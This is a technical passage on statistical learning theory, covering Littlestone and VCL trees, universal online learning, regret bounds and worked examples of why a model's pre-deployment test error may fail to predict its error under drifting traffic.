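A *Littlestone tree* has an input at each node and two branches below it, one for "yes" and one for "no". Every finite path down the tree must agree with some function in the class. An opponent who moves down the tree can declare each prediction wrong without contradicting the class. In 1988 Nick Littlestone proved that if no such tree has more than d levels, some learner makes at most d mistakes on any traffic.

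Threshold functions, which output "yes" for every number at or above some cut-off, have an infinite Littlestone tree. The opponent first asks about ½. If the learner predicts "yes", the opponent declares the answer to be "no", which puts the cut-off above ½, and then asks about ¾. If the learner predicts "no", the opponent declares "yes" and then asks about ¼. The opponent can keep halving the remaining interval forever, making the learner wrong every time.

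A *VCL tree* (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) has one input at the top, two inputs at each node of the second level, three at each node of the third, and so on. Each node has a branch for every combination of answers to its inputs. For thresholds, the tree stops after the first level, because no threshold function gives "yes" for a smaller number and "no" for a larger one.

Hanneke and Wang prove the following results.

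| Concept class | Processes that allow online learning | Does one rule succeed under all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | All | Yes, with finitely many mistakes |
| An infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | All | No |
| An infinite VCL tree | Those that satisfy Condition A | Only if the class satisfies Condition B |

Thresholds belong in the middle row because a learner designed for a particular process can succeed, but no learner succeeds under every process. For example, suppose a learner knows in advance which million numbers it will receive. Thresholds can divide those numbers into "no" and "yes" in at most 1,000,001 ways, so a learner that predicts with the majority of the labelings still consistent with the answers so far makes at most 19 mistakes. But for any learner, some path down the infinite Littlestone tree gives a process under which, with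 positive probability, the learner is wrong at least half the time.

No single rule is enough for thresholds, even though Blanchard's rule is enough for the much larger class of all measurable functions. An optimistically universal rule has to succeed under every learnable process, and a smaller class makes more processes learnable. The opponent's inputs in the threshold example never repeat, so they violate Condition 2. No learner could succeed on them for all measurable functions, so Blanchard's rule does not have to.

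If a class has an infinite VCL tree, Hanneke and Wang construct a process under which no learner succeeds, even one that knows the process. The inputs go through the nodes of a modified tree level by level, and each node has twice as many inputs as the one before. By the end of each node, its inputs therefore make up just over half of all inputs so far, as the latest point does in the doubling example. A random path down the tree decides the correct answers. At each node on the path, the learner can only guess, so its expected error rate at the end of that node is at least about a quarter.

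Condition A describes the processes that remain learnable in this case. It requires a list of fixed prediction rules, called experts, which can differ between processes. For every allowed target, the error rate of the best expert among the first i_n must go to zero as the number of inputs n grows. The number i_n may grow quickly, as long as its logarithm grows more slowly than n. Condition B requires a single list that works for every learnable process. For the class of all measurable functions, both conditions reduce to Condition 2.

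*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) extends this work to questions with infinitely many possible answers. In *transductive* online learning, the learner knows the whole sequence of inputs in advance and receives the correct answers one at a time. For example, a company might process an archive of documents in a fixed order while an expert corrects each result. Depending on the concept class, the best possible number of mistakes stays bounded, grows like the logarithm of the number of inputs, or does not grow more slowly than the number of inputs. Thresholds fall in the logarithmic case.

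An opponent has less freedom in this setting because the published sequence must include inputs from branches that the path never takes. Those inputs also need correct answers, which must not depend on where the path goes later. Hanneke and Wang call a tree with this property *indifferent*. With two possible answers, every class with an infinite tree of either kind also has an infinite indifferent one. They show that this is false with infinitely many possible answers, so their 2026 theorem uses indifferent trees. They also extend the conditions for learnability to a learner that knows only the probabilities of the input process.

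### Noisy and adversarial answers

The results so far mostly assume that each input has one correct answer that never changes. With noise or concept drift, no learner may be able to bring its error rate to zero, so theorists compare it with fixed prediction functions instead. The *regret* against a function f is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of f on the same inputs. A learner is universally consistent in this setting if, for every fixed f,

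limsup as T → ∞ of (1/T) × [regret against f after T inputs] ≤ 0, with probability one.

Low regret limits how many more errors a learner makes than the best fixed function, but it does not limit the error rate itself. Suppose the labels for cats and dogs swap every day. Any fixed function that tells cats from dogs is then wrong about half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time can have low regret. If some fixed function is always right, low regret does imply a low error rate.

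*Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* gives a rule that meets this requirement whenever the inputs satisfy Condition 1, with no restriction on the answers. Stationary inputs satisfy Condition 1. Earlier theorems for stationary data required the inputs and answers to be jointly stationary and ergodic.

The rule builds on Hedge, an older algorithm for combining N predictors. All predictors start with equal weight. After each answer, Hedge reduces the weight of those that were wrong by a small percentage. For each prediction, it picks one predictor at random in proportion to the weights and copies its answer. After n inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

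mistakes of Hedge ≤ mistakes of the best predictor + √(n ln(N) / 2) + √(n ln(1/δ) / 2).

For 1,000 predictors, a million inputs and 95% confidence, the two square roots add up to about 3,080 mistakes, or 0.31% of the inputs. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs and answers that is not affected by the predictions. But it depends on how often the best predictor is wrong, which nobody knows before release. Hedge's error rate is at most 2.31% if the best predictor is wrong on 2% of the inputs, and at most 30.31% if it is wrong on 30%.

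The rule works in stages, adding one function to its list at each stage, so that it can compete with every function instead of a fixed list. Under Condition 1, a single infinite list contains good approximations to all functions. The resulting bound is much weaker. After n inputs, the rule's error rate exceeds that of the best of the first n^(1/4) functions by at most 19 √(ln n) / n^(1/4), plus a term that approaches zero at an unknown speed. For a million inputs, the first term is above 2, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a trillion inputs, the first term is 10 percentage points, and the rule is compared with the best of only 1,000 functions.

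Correct answers can also depend on a model's earlier predictions. For example, if a clinic publishes forecasts of its busy hours, patients may come at other times. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* covers answers that depend in any way on the model's past predictions and random choices. The model has to make some choices at random, because an opponent who could work out each prediction beforehand could make all of them wrong, even though at least one of two fixed strategies, always answering "yes" or always answering "no", would be right at least half the time.

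Condition 2 remains sufficient for classification, even with countably many possible answers. Noise, drift and opponents therefore do not reduce the set of processes under which learning is possible, although the guarantee is now about regret. The same paper proves that Condition 1 is necessary for some more complicated kinds of answer. The result depends on whether a learner that sees no inputs can predict nearly as well as the best constant answer within a finite time. Similarly, Hanneke and Wang found that their 2025 results for concept classes stay the same when the answers are arbitrary and regret replaces the number of mistakes.

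### Unbounded losses

If the loss from a single mistake can be arbitrarily large, rare mistakes can still keep the average loss high. In the doubling example, a mistake at step 2^k might have a loss of 2^k, which alone brings the average loss up to that step to 1. Hanneke's *Condition 3* is necessary and sufficient for universal consistency with unbounded losses, whether the learner is frozen, self-adaptive or online. Only processes that visit finitely many different inputs satisfy it, and Blanchard notes that memorisation is enough for these. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* relaxes this requirement by showing that the results for bounded losses carry over if very large answers contribute little to the long-run average. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) instead restricts the target functions, for independent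 data from one distribution. It proves, under mild technical assumptions, that a consistent learner exists exactly when the class of target functions has no infinite Littlestone tree in which the distance between the two answers at a node grows without limit. If there is such a tree, every learner has infinite expected loss on some distribution, however many examples it has trained on.

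## Why the possibility of learning does not make a test result transfer

Learnability theorems describe learners that can train on more and more data, but a pre-deployment test evaluates one finished model. If the correct answers never change and the model always gives the same output for the same input, the inputs it gets wrong form a fixed set E. The test error rate is the share of test inputs in E, and the deployed error rate is the share of traffic in E. The test result therefore transfers only if these two shares are about equal.

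Condition 1 does not ensure this, because it concerns sequences of regions that shrink to nothing, and E is fixed. Visits to E can become much more common after the test without violating the condition.

### A process with two inputs

Hanneke describes a process with two inputs, a and b, that switches between them at steps 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. He uses it to show that a process can satisfy Condition 1 even if the relative frequencies of its inputs never converge. The error rates below follow from the definitions for a fixed model that is wrong on a and right on b; they are not in his paper.

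| Steps | Input | Mistakes in these steps | Mistakes so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3–8 | b | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| 9–26 | a | 18 | 20 | 77% |
| 27–80 | b | 0 | 20 | 25% |
| 81–242 | a | 162 | 182 | 75% |
| 243–728 | b | 0 | 182 | 25% |

The running average swings between 25% and about 75% forever, so it has no limit. The long-run error rate is defined as a limit superior, so it reflects only the upper end, 75%.

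Suppose the developers test the model on the first 80 inputs and then release it. With 20 mistakes on those 80 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 39% (25% + 13.7%) at 95% confidence. The model then gets all of the next 162 inputs wrong.

A larger test would make the bound tighter without making it more reliable. After 59,048 inputs the test error is again 25%, and the formula gives a bound of 25.5%, but the model gets the next 118,098 inputs wrong. Using only recent data would be worse, because a test on steps 27 to 80 would show no mistakes.

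Hoeffding's inequality still holds because the sequence involves no chance, which makes the inputs trivially independent. But it bounds only the average error probability over the 80 test steps, which is 25% and therefore below the 39% bound.

Learning is still easy under this process. If a sequence of regions shrinks to nothing, its regions eventually contain neither a nor b, so Condition 1 holds. A learner that memorises the answers to the first three inputs has seen both a and b, and never makes another mistake. But this does not help users of the model that the developers released.

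The same problem can arise in any input space with at least two inputs. When the space is finite, as it is for a language model with a maximum input length, every process satisfies Condition 1, whether or not test results transfer under it. The condition therefore can't be used to identify the processes under which test results transfer.

Universal consistency is also a weak requirement for a learner. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a learner called Memorize that meets the usual definition of consistency, and argues that this casts doubt on how useful such guarantees are.

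### A result that transfers although learning is impossible

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3, and so on, and a fixed model is wrong on every even number. A test on 10,000 consecutive inputs shows exactly 5,000 mistakes, and so does every later stretch of 10,000. The error rate is more predictable here than it would be with independent draws from one distribution, where it would typically vary by about half a percentage point in a sample of this size.

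But every input is new, so the first T inputs include T different numbers. This violates Condition 2 and therefore Condition 1. No learner is universally consistent under this process, even if it receives the correct answer after every prediction.

Whether a test result transfers also depends on the model. A second model could receive the same inputs and be wrong on inputs 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127, and so on. Its error rate is 33% over the first 63 inputs and 67% over the first 127, and it keeps swinging between about those two values.

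A given model's test result can therefore transfer when universal learning is impossible, and fail to transfer even when such learning is easy. The connection is closer across all models. Any region of the input space could be the error region of some model, so if the running error rate converged for every possible fixed model, the process would have convergent relative frequencies. Hanneke proves that every such process satisfies Condition 1, so universal learning would be possible. The process with two inputs shows that the converse is false.

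### Convergent relative frequencies

Hanneke's proof starts with the probability that an input falls in a region A, averaged over the first m steps. For each m, the averages for all regions together form a probability distribution. If the share of inputs in every region converges, so do these averages. By the Vitali–Hahn–Saks theorem from measure theory, their limits then also form a probability distribution. Under any probability distribution, the probabilities of regions that shrink to nothing go to zero, so Condition 1 holds.

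The inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on show what goes wrong without convergence. After m steps, each number up to m has a 1/m share of the traffic. In the limit, every number has a share of zero, although together the numbers make up all of the traffic. No probability distribution on the whole numbers has this property, so the frequencies of some regions, such as the error region of the second model above, cannot converge.

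If relative frequencies do converge, a fixed model's test error on the first n inputs approaches its long-run error rate as n grows, because both come from the same running average. This does not guarantee that the test error is close to the deployed error rate over a short period. Suppose the running average is within ε of the long-run error rate both at the end of a test on n inputs and after m further inputs. A little algebra shows that the deployed error rate over those m inputs is then within

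ε × (1 + 2n/m)

of the long-run error rate. If the deployment period is as long as the test, the possible gap is 3ε. If it is a hundredth as long, the possible gap is 201ε.

Suppose a model makes mistakes only in bursts. The bursts begin at inputs 1, 4, 16 and 64 and last for 1, 2, 4 and 8 inputs, and the pattern continues. The long-run error rate is zero, and a test on the first 1,048,575 inputs would show 1,023 mistakes, an error rate below 0.1%. But the model would get all of the next 1,024 inputs wrong.

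There is also no test size that is large enough for all processes with convergent relative frequencies. For any N, traffic could consist of input a for the first N steps and input b from then on. Every relative frequency converges, but a model that is wrong only on b makes no mistakes in a test on the first N inputs and then gets every later input wrong.

### Why stationarity and ergodicity give no rate

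Stationarity rules out a switch at a predetermined step, but it allows rare switches at random times, as in the earlier example of traffic with two regimes. Suppose a model is always right in one regime and always wrong in the other.

Suppose traffic spends 6% of the time in the good regime, where the model makes no mistakes, and the model is always wrong the rest of the time. Its long-run error rate is then 94%. If traffic also starts in the good regime with 6% probability, and switches are rare enough compared with the length of the test, nearly 6% of tests fall entirely within that regime and show no mistakes. A bound with 95% confidence can be too low in at most 5% of tests, and perfect results are more common than that, so the bound must be at least 94% after a perfect result. If the good regime's share is closer to 5%, the bound must be almost 95%. An upper bound that covers every stationary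 ergodic process is therefore nearly useless, however many inputs the developers test.

Knowing the process would not fully solve the problem, because convergence can also be slow for some error regions. Ulrich Krengel proved this in 1978 for every ergodic system of a standard kind in which each state determines the next, such as a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. For any chosen rate of convergence, however slow, such a system has a region whose relative frequency converges more slowly. *Slow convergences of the ergodic averages* (Ryzhikov, 2022) proves this result again.

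Warren (2019), in *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups*, gives a proof along Krengel's lines. It starts with a region that takes up half of the space and changes it repeatedly:

1. Divide almost all of the system's path into very long stretches of equal length.
2. In each stretch, choose a window that makes up only a small share of it.
3. Change the region so that the visits within each window come one after another instead of being scattered. The number of visits stays the same, so the region still takes up half of the space.
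4. Repeat with much longer windows and stretches, changing a smaller part of the region each time.

After step 3, half of each window lies either entirely inside the region or entirely outside it. The running average cannot be very close to 50% both before and after such a long run. The changes to the region shrink so quickly that it approaches a final region, whose relative frequency converges to 50%. But for almost every starting point, the gap between the relative frequency and 50% exceeds any given multiple of the chosen rate infinitely often. If a model is wrong exactly on this final region, its test error converges to 50% just as slowly.

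The averages can also stay misleading for a very long time. In *Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages*, Ryzhikov (2025) takes a function whose averages have nearly settled after N steps, then sets it to zero on a small part of the space where the system spends extremely long stretches. The averages over N steps stay the same for most starting points, but their limit changes. The gap between the averages and the new limit can remain above a fixed positive amount for every length from N to N^(N^N). For N = 10, the upper end is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. If the function marks the inputs that a model gets right, setting it to zero adds mistakes that most tests on N inputs would miss.

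Warren points out that the usual stronger assumptions about the system, such as mixing, do not remove the problem. Mixing here means that any two events become nearly independent as the time between them grows, with no single limit on how long this takes that holds for every pair. The proof works because it allows every possible region. For some special systems, researchers have proved convergence rates for functions with a known limit on how sharply they change between nearby points. Those rates do not cover a count of mistakes, because the score jumps between 0 and 1. *Optimal rates of uniform convergence for weighted Birkhoff averages* (2026) cites systems in which the averages of even very smooth functions converge arbitrarily slowly, and concludes that explicit rates are possible only for specific systems.

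If developers knew the system, the error region and the long-run error rate, they could calculate how long a test would have to be. Warren sketches a method by Avigad and colleagues for doing this. But developers don't know the long-run error rate in advance, because the test is supposed to estimate it.

Stationarity does limit how often the running error rate can swing. Warren cites an inequality of Errett Bishop's. Applied to a model with long-run error rate L, it limits the chance that the running error rate rises from α or below to β or above at least k times:

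chance ≤ L / (k × (β − α)).

For a stationary process with a long-run error rate of 10%, Bishop's inequality implies at most a 5% chance that the error rate rises from 5% to 15% 20 or more times. The process with two inputs is not stationary, and its error rate rises from 25% to 75% infinitely often. Even for a stationary process, Bishop's inequality does not limit when the rises happen, so the first one could come long after the test.

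Developers often compare many models on the same data, so they need all the test errors to be accurate at once. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (Adams and Nobel, 2010) proves a result that covers this case. Suppose the error regions of a countable family of models, meaning the sets of examples each model gets wrong, have a finite VC dimension. Then under every stationary ergodic process, the largest gap between a model's test error and its long-run value goes to zero as the test sample grows. The VC dimension measures the complexity of a family of regions by the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset.

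For independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the largest gap exceeds t after m inputs is at most

c₁ × (m + 1)^V × exp(−c₂mt²),

where V is the VC dimension and c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on the distribution. Adams and Nobel explain that no such bound is possible for all stationary ergodic processes, because convergence "can be arbitrarily slow". They cite other researchers who obtained rates from stricter mixing assumptions, which put numerical limits on the dependence between the past and the distant future. Such limits are an extra assumption about the process, and Condition 1 does not supply them.

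### What Condition 1 does guarantee

If the input space is divided into regions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Condition 1 implies that traffic from regions the first n inputs missed becomes rare as n grows. Hanneke's argument is that inputs fall infinitely often in any region with a positive long-run frequency, so the first n inputs include one from that region once n is large enough. For any fixed k, then, the regions among the first k that are still missed eventually all have a long-run frequency of zero. The other missed regions are numbered above k, and by Condition 1 the combined frequency of all regions above k goes to zero as k grows.

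It follows that if a model is right on every input in the regions the test visited, its long-run error rate is at most the frequency of the regions the test missed. But a few correct answers in a region do not prove that the model is right throughout it. If the model is wrong in a familiar region, its error rate depends on how often traffic returns there, which Condition 1 does not limit. In the process with two inputs, both inputs are familiar after step 3, yet the error rate never settles.

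The guarantee also applies only in the limit. If traffic switches permanently from a to b after a billion inputs, Condition 1 holds, but all later traffic falls in regions that the first billion inputs missed.

Condition 1 also lets developers bound the combined long-run frequency of rare kinds of input by adding up their separate frequencies, even when there are infinitely many kinds. This bound fails for the input sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each number has a long-run frequency of zero but all of them together have a frequency of one. Without Condition 1, developers could correctly judge that each rare kind of request is negligible in the long run and still be wrong about all the rare kinds combined.

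### Why no test can reliably detect learnability

Hanneke's Theorem 43 shows that if the input space is infinite, no method can reliably determine from data whether a developer's traffic allows universal learning. A method here is any rule, possibly randomized, that examines the first n inputs and returns "learnable" or "not learnable". It is reliable, or *consistent*, if for every process generating the inputs, the probability of a correct answer goes to one as n grows.

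The proof uses the alternating process from the section on online learning, which repeats one old input until the method is more likely to return "learnable" than "not learnable", then uses only new inputs until the reverse is true. Hanneke can calculate how likely the method is to return each verdict for any sequence of inputs, so he can fix the whole process in advance. If a phase of repetition never ends, Condition 1 holds and "learnable" is correct. If a phase of new inputs never ends, Condition 2 fails and "not learnable" is correct. The method fails in both cases, because a phase continues only while the correct verdict is not the more likely one. If every phase ends, the method never settles on a verdict, so it fails whether or not the process is learnable.

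For example, a method might return "learnable" whenever distinct inputs make up less than 10% of all inputs so far. The construction repeats the first input until step 11, when the share of distinct inputs falls to 1 in 11 and the method returns "learnable". It uses a new input at step 12, which raises the share to 2 in 12 and changes the verdict. It then repeats the first input until step 21 and uses another new one at step 22. Adding one new input in every ten steps forever violates Condition 2, but the method still returns "learnable" at steps 11, 21, 31 and so on.

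A stricter threshold does not help. Suppose the method returns "learnable" only if the number of different inputs is less than the square root of n. The construction now uses new inputs ever more rarely, so the process satisfies Condition 1 and is learnable, but the method's verdict still changes infinitely often.

Hanneke also mentions a simpler argument for uncountable spaces such as the real numbers. A random process that draws infinitely many numbers independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 satisfies Condition 1 and is learnable. A second process always generates exactly the numbers in one sequence drawn this way. It fails Condition 2 because every number in the sequence is new. The data are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish them.

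The two cases differ in how the target function relates to the inputs. For the random process, the target is fixed before the numbers are drawn. For the fixed sequence, universal consistency also covers targets tailored to those particular numbers, for example by tossing a coin to set the target's value at each one. No one can tell from the data which description is right.

Tests of stationarity have a similar limitation. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (2015) describes a set of individual sequences that such tests cannot distinguish from typical output of a stationary process. If an analyst applies a suitable test to a moving window along one of these sequences, the test rejects stationarity no more often in the long run than its nominal false-alarm rate, such as 5%.

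### What data can still show

Theorem 43 rules out a consistent method, meaning one that eventually gives the right verdict for every process. Data can still be useful, because developers can ask narrower questions or assume more about the process. Even a consistent method might not help them. For example, every process is learnable in a finite input space, so a method that always returns "learnable" is consistent there but gives no information about any model's error rate.

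If developers assume that their data come from a stationary ergodic process, they can test some specific hypotheses. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) gives a test of whether a sample comes from one process that the analyst knows. If it does, the chance of a false alarm is at most a level that the analyst chooses. If the sample comes from any other stationary ergodic process, the test misses the difference only finitely many times as the sample grows.

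*A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2009) identifies exactly which families of processes allow a test with these two properties. Independence is one hypothesis that doesn't allow such a test. *Independence clustering (without a matrix)* (2017) proves this with two independent processes that look dependent in every run. For example, two sequences might each alternate between 0 and 1, with separate coin tosses to decide where they start. The sequences are independent, but in any one run they are either always equal or always opposite.

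Developers would most like to know whether their test data and their traffic come from the same process. According to Ryabko's *Uniform hypothesis testing for finite-valued stationary processes* (2011), no consistent test can answer this for all stationary ergodic processes, even under the weakest definition of consistency. If a process rarely switches between regimes, two samples from it can fall in different regimes and look just like samples from two different processes. When no consistent test exists, Ryabko suggests restricting the hypotheses to smaller classes of processes. With suitable restrictions, some tests are *uniformly consistent*, meaning that for any chosen level, a known sample size is enough to keep the chance of error below it.

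Comparing two finite periods requires much less. Suppose unusual inputs make up 5% of 10,000 test inputs and 30% of 10,000 inputs from the following month. If the inputs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the average probability of an unusual input was at most 6.4% in the test and at least 28.6% in that month. This holds even if the probability varies from input to input within each period. The result is strong evidence that the old test gave too little weight to unusual inputs, but it does not settle whether the process is learnable or what will happen next year.

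More detailed reporting can also make an existing test more useful. In the process with two inputs, the developers could report that the model is always wrong on a and always right on b, instead of a single error rate of 25%. That result remains true as long as the correct answers stay the same. The deployed error rate over any period then equals the share of a in the traffic, although the test cannot predict that share.

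## Error bounds that assume a limit on drift

If developers assume a limit on how far a finished model's traffic can move away from the test data, a finite test can bound the model's error rate over a finite deployment. The bound can fail if the traffic moves further than they assumed. Condition 1 does not limit how far any particular stretch of traffic can move.

### Total variation and likelihood ratios

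A fixed model is wrong on some set E of input-answer pairs. Let P be the distribution of pairs in the test and Q their distribution in later traffic, so that the model's error probability is P(E) before release and Q(E) afterwards. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of pairs. Since E is one of those sets,

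Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

Developers can instead assume that no set of pairs becomes more than k times as likely. Then

Q(E) ≤ k × P(E).

Both bounds cover concept drift as well as covariate shift, because the pairs include the correct answers.

The earlier classifier's error probability rises from 2% to 7% when the share of unusual inputs grows from 5% to 30%. The total variation distance is 25 percentage points, which gives a bound of 27%, and k is 6, which gives a bound of 12%. Both bounds are loose because they allow for a worse change, in which the inputs that become more common are the ones the model gets wrong. A developer who knows only the distance or only k cannot rule this out. The developer also has to use the test's upper limit of 3.2% in place of the true 2%, which raises the bounds to about 28% and 19%.

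The likelihood-ratio bound works better than the total variation bound when mistakes are rare. If a model errs once in 100,000 test cases and no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common after deployment (k = 10), the model will err at most once in 10,000 cases. A total variation distance of one percentage point would allow about one error in 100 cases, a hundred times as many. But if 1% of deployed traffic is of a kind that could not have occurred in the test, k is infinite and the likelihood-ratio bound gives no limit, while the total variation bound rises by only one percentage point.

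Developers can combine the two bounds. Let H be the largest value of Q(A) − k × P(A) over all sets A. Then Q(E) is at most k × P(E) + H. For example, if 1% of traffic is entirely new and everything else at most doubles in frequency, an error probability of 2% can rise to at most 5%.

The size of the change is hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of long messages may have no message in common even if they come from the same distribution, so the lack of overlap does not show how far apart the distributions are.

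### Discrepancy

Total variation covers every possible set of input-label pairs, including many unrelated to the model's mistakes. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) uses a narrower measure called *discrepancy*, the largest change in expected loss for any model in a chosen class.

They illustrate the difference with points spread evenly over a tall rectangle, which then moves vertically until its old and new positions barely overlap. If the rectangle is 100 units high and the overlap is 2 units, the total variation distance is 98%. But suppose the correct answer and every model in the class depend only on a point's horizontal position. The distribution of horizontal positions hasn't changed, so every model keeps its error rate and the discrepancy is zero.

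A smaller class gives a smaller discrepancy. If the class contains only the tested model, the discrepancy is exactly the change in that model's error rate, which is what the developers wanted to know.

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, extend the idea to inputs that depend on one another. They also let each past case t have its own weight q_t. Let Z_t be the input-answer pair at step t and f(Z_t) a model's loss on it. Their discrepancy is

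disc(q) = sup over f of ( E[f(Z_{T+1}) | Z_1, ..., Z_T] − Σ q_t E[f(Z_t) | Z_1, ..., Z_{t−1}] ).

It compares the expected loss at the next step with a weighted average of expected losses at past steps, each given what had happened by then. For one fixed model, their main theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

next error probability ≤ weighted test error + disc(q) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) × Σ q_t² ).

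With 10,000 equally weighted cases and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 2.4 percentage points. That is twice the Hoeffding term for the same test, but this bound doesn't require the cases to be independent.

Weighting past data suitably can reduce the discrepancy. In one of their examples, a marker moves around a ring, and its chance of stepping left or right depends on its position. Weighting all past moves equally generally leaves some discrepancy. Using only past moves from the marker's current position removes it, but on a ring with 100 positions, that may be only about 100 of 10,000 past moves.

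Kuznetsov and Mohri acknowledge that no one can estimate the full discrepancy without a further assumption, because the next case has not happened yet. They therefore split it into the difference between the weighted past and the last s cases, which they can estimate from data, and the difference between the last s cases and the next case, which they have to assume is small. If the distribution moves by at most γ per step in total variation, the second difference is at most (s + 1)γ/2 for an error rate. With s = 10,000 and γ equal to one millionth, this bound is half a percentage point.

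### Domain adaptation

Evaluators sometimes have unlabelled traffic to compare with the test data. Ben-David and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a model trained on a labelled *source* domain has to work on a *target* domain with few or no labels. For example, a company might train a spam filter on its current users' email and then give it to a new user.

Their simplest theorem bounds the target error by the source error, plus twice the total variation distance between the source and target inputs, plus the average difference between the correct answers in the two domains. The argument above shows that the factor of two is unnecessary.

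Their main theorem replaces total variation with something evaluators can estimate. Choose a class of models that includes the tested one. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. Let D be the largest difference between these two shares for any pair. Then

target error ≤ source error + D + λ,

where λ is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

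To prove this, let h be the tested model and h* the model that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which they disagree. That share exceeds the share of source inputs on which they disagree by at most D, and the source share is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

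Evaluators can estimate D from unlabelled samples because measuring disagreement requires no labels. Estimating λ does require target labels, because λ includes the error of h* on the target. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not have needed to adapt a source model.

In the earlier example where cats and dogs swap labels, D is zero. Every model is right about each picture in exactly one of the two domains, so λ is 100%. The bound is correct, but the change appears only in λ, which evaluators cannot observe. Shrinking the class does not help. If it contains only the tested model, D is zero and λ is the sum of that model's source and target errors, so the bound on the target error includes the target error.

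Estimating D also takes a lot of data. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension d, the theorem adds

4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, using linear models with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the extra term in the error bound is about 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 12 billion reviews for each type of product.

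They trained a classifier to tell reviews of different products apart and used its accuracy as a rough measure of distance, rather than using the bound as a numerical forecast. Models trained on types of product more distant from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews. They ignored λ because a single model that relies on generally positive and negative words would probably work for all the products. That judgement is reasonable for reviews, but it comes from knowledge of the task, and they could not have confirmed it from the unlabelled data.

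### How much old data to use

When traffic drifts, including old test cases makes the sample larger but less representative of current traffic. In *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) analysed learning when there is a limit on how much the probability of any set of examples can change. His upper bound on the chance of a mistake falls at first as examples accumulate, then levels off at a value that depends on this limit.

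The same kind of cap gives a bound for a fixed model. Suppose the distribution of input-answer pairs can move by at most Δ per request, measured in total variation, and the cases are independent. The model's error probability i requests ago was then within iΔ of its present value. Over the latest n cases, the average difference is at most about nΔ/2. Adding the Hoeffding term gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

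present error probability ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + nΔ/2.

If Δ is one millionth and the confidence level is 95%, the allowances in percentage points are as follows.

| Latest cases used | Sampling error | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| 11,400 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |

Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best window,

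n = ( ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²) )^(1/3),

which is about 11,400 cases here. The present error probability is then at most about 1.7 points above the test error. A guarantee in both directions needs a window of about 12,300 cases and has a margin of about 1.8 points.

This bound applies only to the moment the test ends. The error probability can still rise by one millionth per request, so it could be 10 percentage points higher after another 100,000 requests. The average increase over those requests is at most about 5 points. A test error of 2% therefore gives a bound of about 3.7% when the test ends and 8.7% for the average over the next 100,000 requests. Changing the window would not reduce the extra 5 points, because they depend only on the cap on drift and the length of the deployment. Over a million requests, the average could rise by up to 50 points.

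Whether a cap of one millionth is plausible depends on the volume of traffic. For a service with a million requests a day, it would let the entire distribution change in a day. The calculation also assumes that developers know the correct answer to every past request. If they label only one request in ten, the distribution can move ten times as far between labelled cases. The best window is then about 2,500 labelled cases, and the allowance for the present rises to 3.7 points.

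At the best window, the total allowance is proportional to the cube root of Δ, so halving it requires drift to be eight times slower. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, found nearly the same trade-off for learners. A learner can come within ε of the best model in a class of VC dimension d if the distribution moves by at most about ε³ / (d ln(1/ε)) per step. They also proved that a limit of about ε³/d is necessary. If the target function is fixed and the answers contain no noise, a limit proportional to ε² / (d ln(1/ε)) is enough.

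### Windows that adapt to past drift

Developers rarely know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a method for choosing the window without it, even if every example comes from a different distribution. It works as follows:

1. Start with the latest example.
2. Compare the average losses over the latest r examples with those over the latest 2r, for every model in the class.
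3. If the largest difference is small enough to be sampling error, double the window and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and use the latest r examples.

They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee for any window, apart from a very small logarithmic term, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

Adapting to the data can help a lot when traffic keeps returning to an earlier distribution. In one of their examples, the correct answers in two small regions change back and forth, so the distribution moves by Δ at nearly every step but always stays within Δ of its current state. The adaptive method can use all of the old data, whereas a method that relies only on the cap on drift discards most of it because it has to allow for drift in a single direction.

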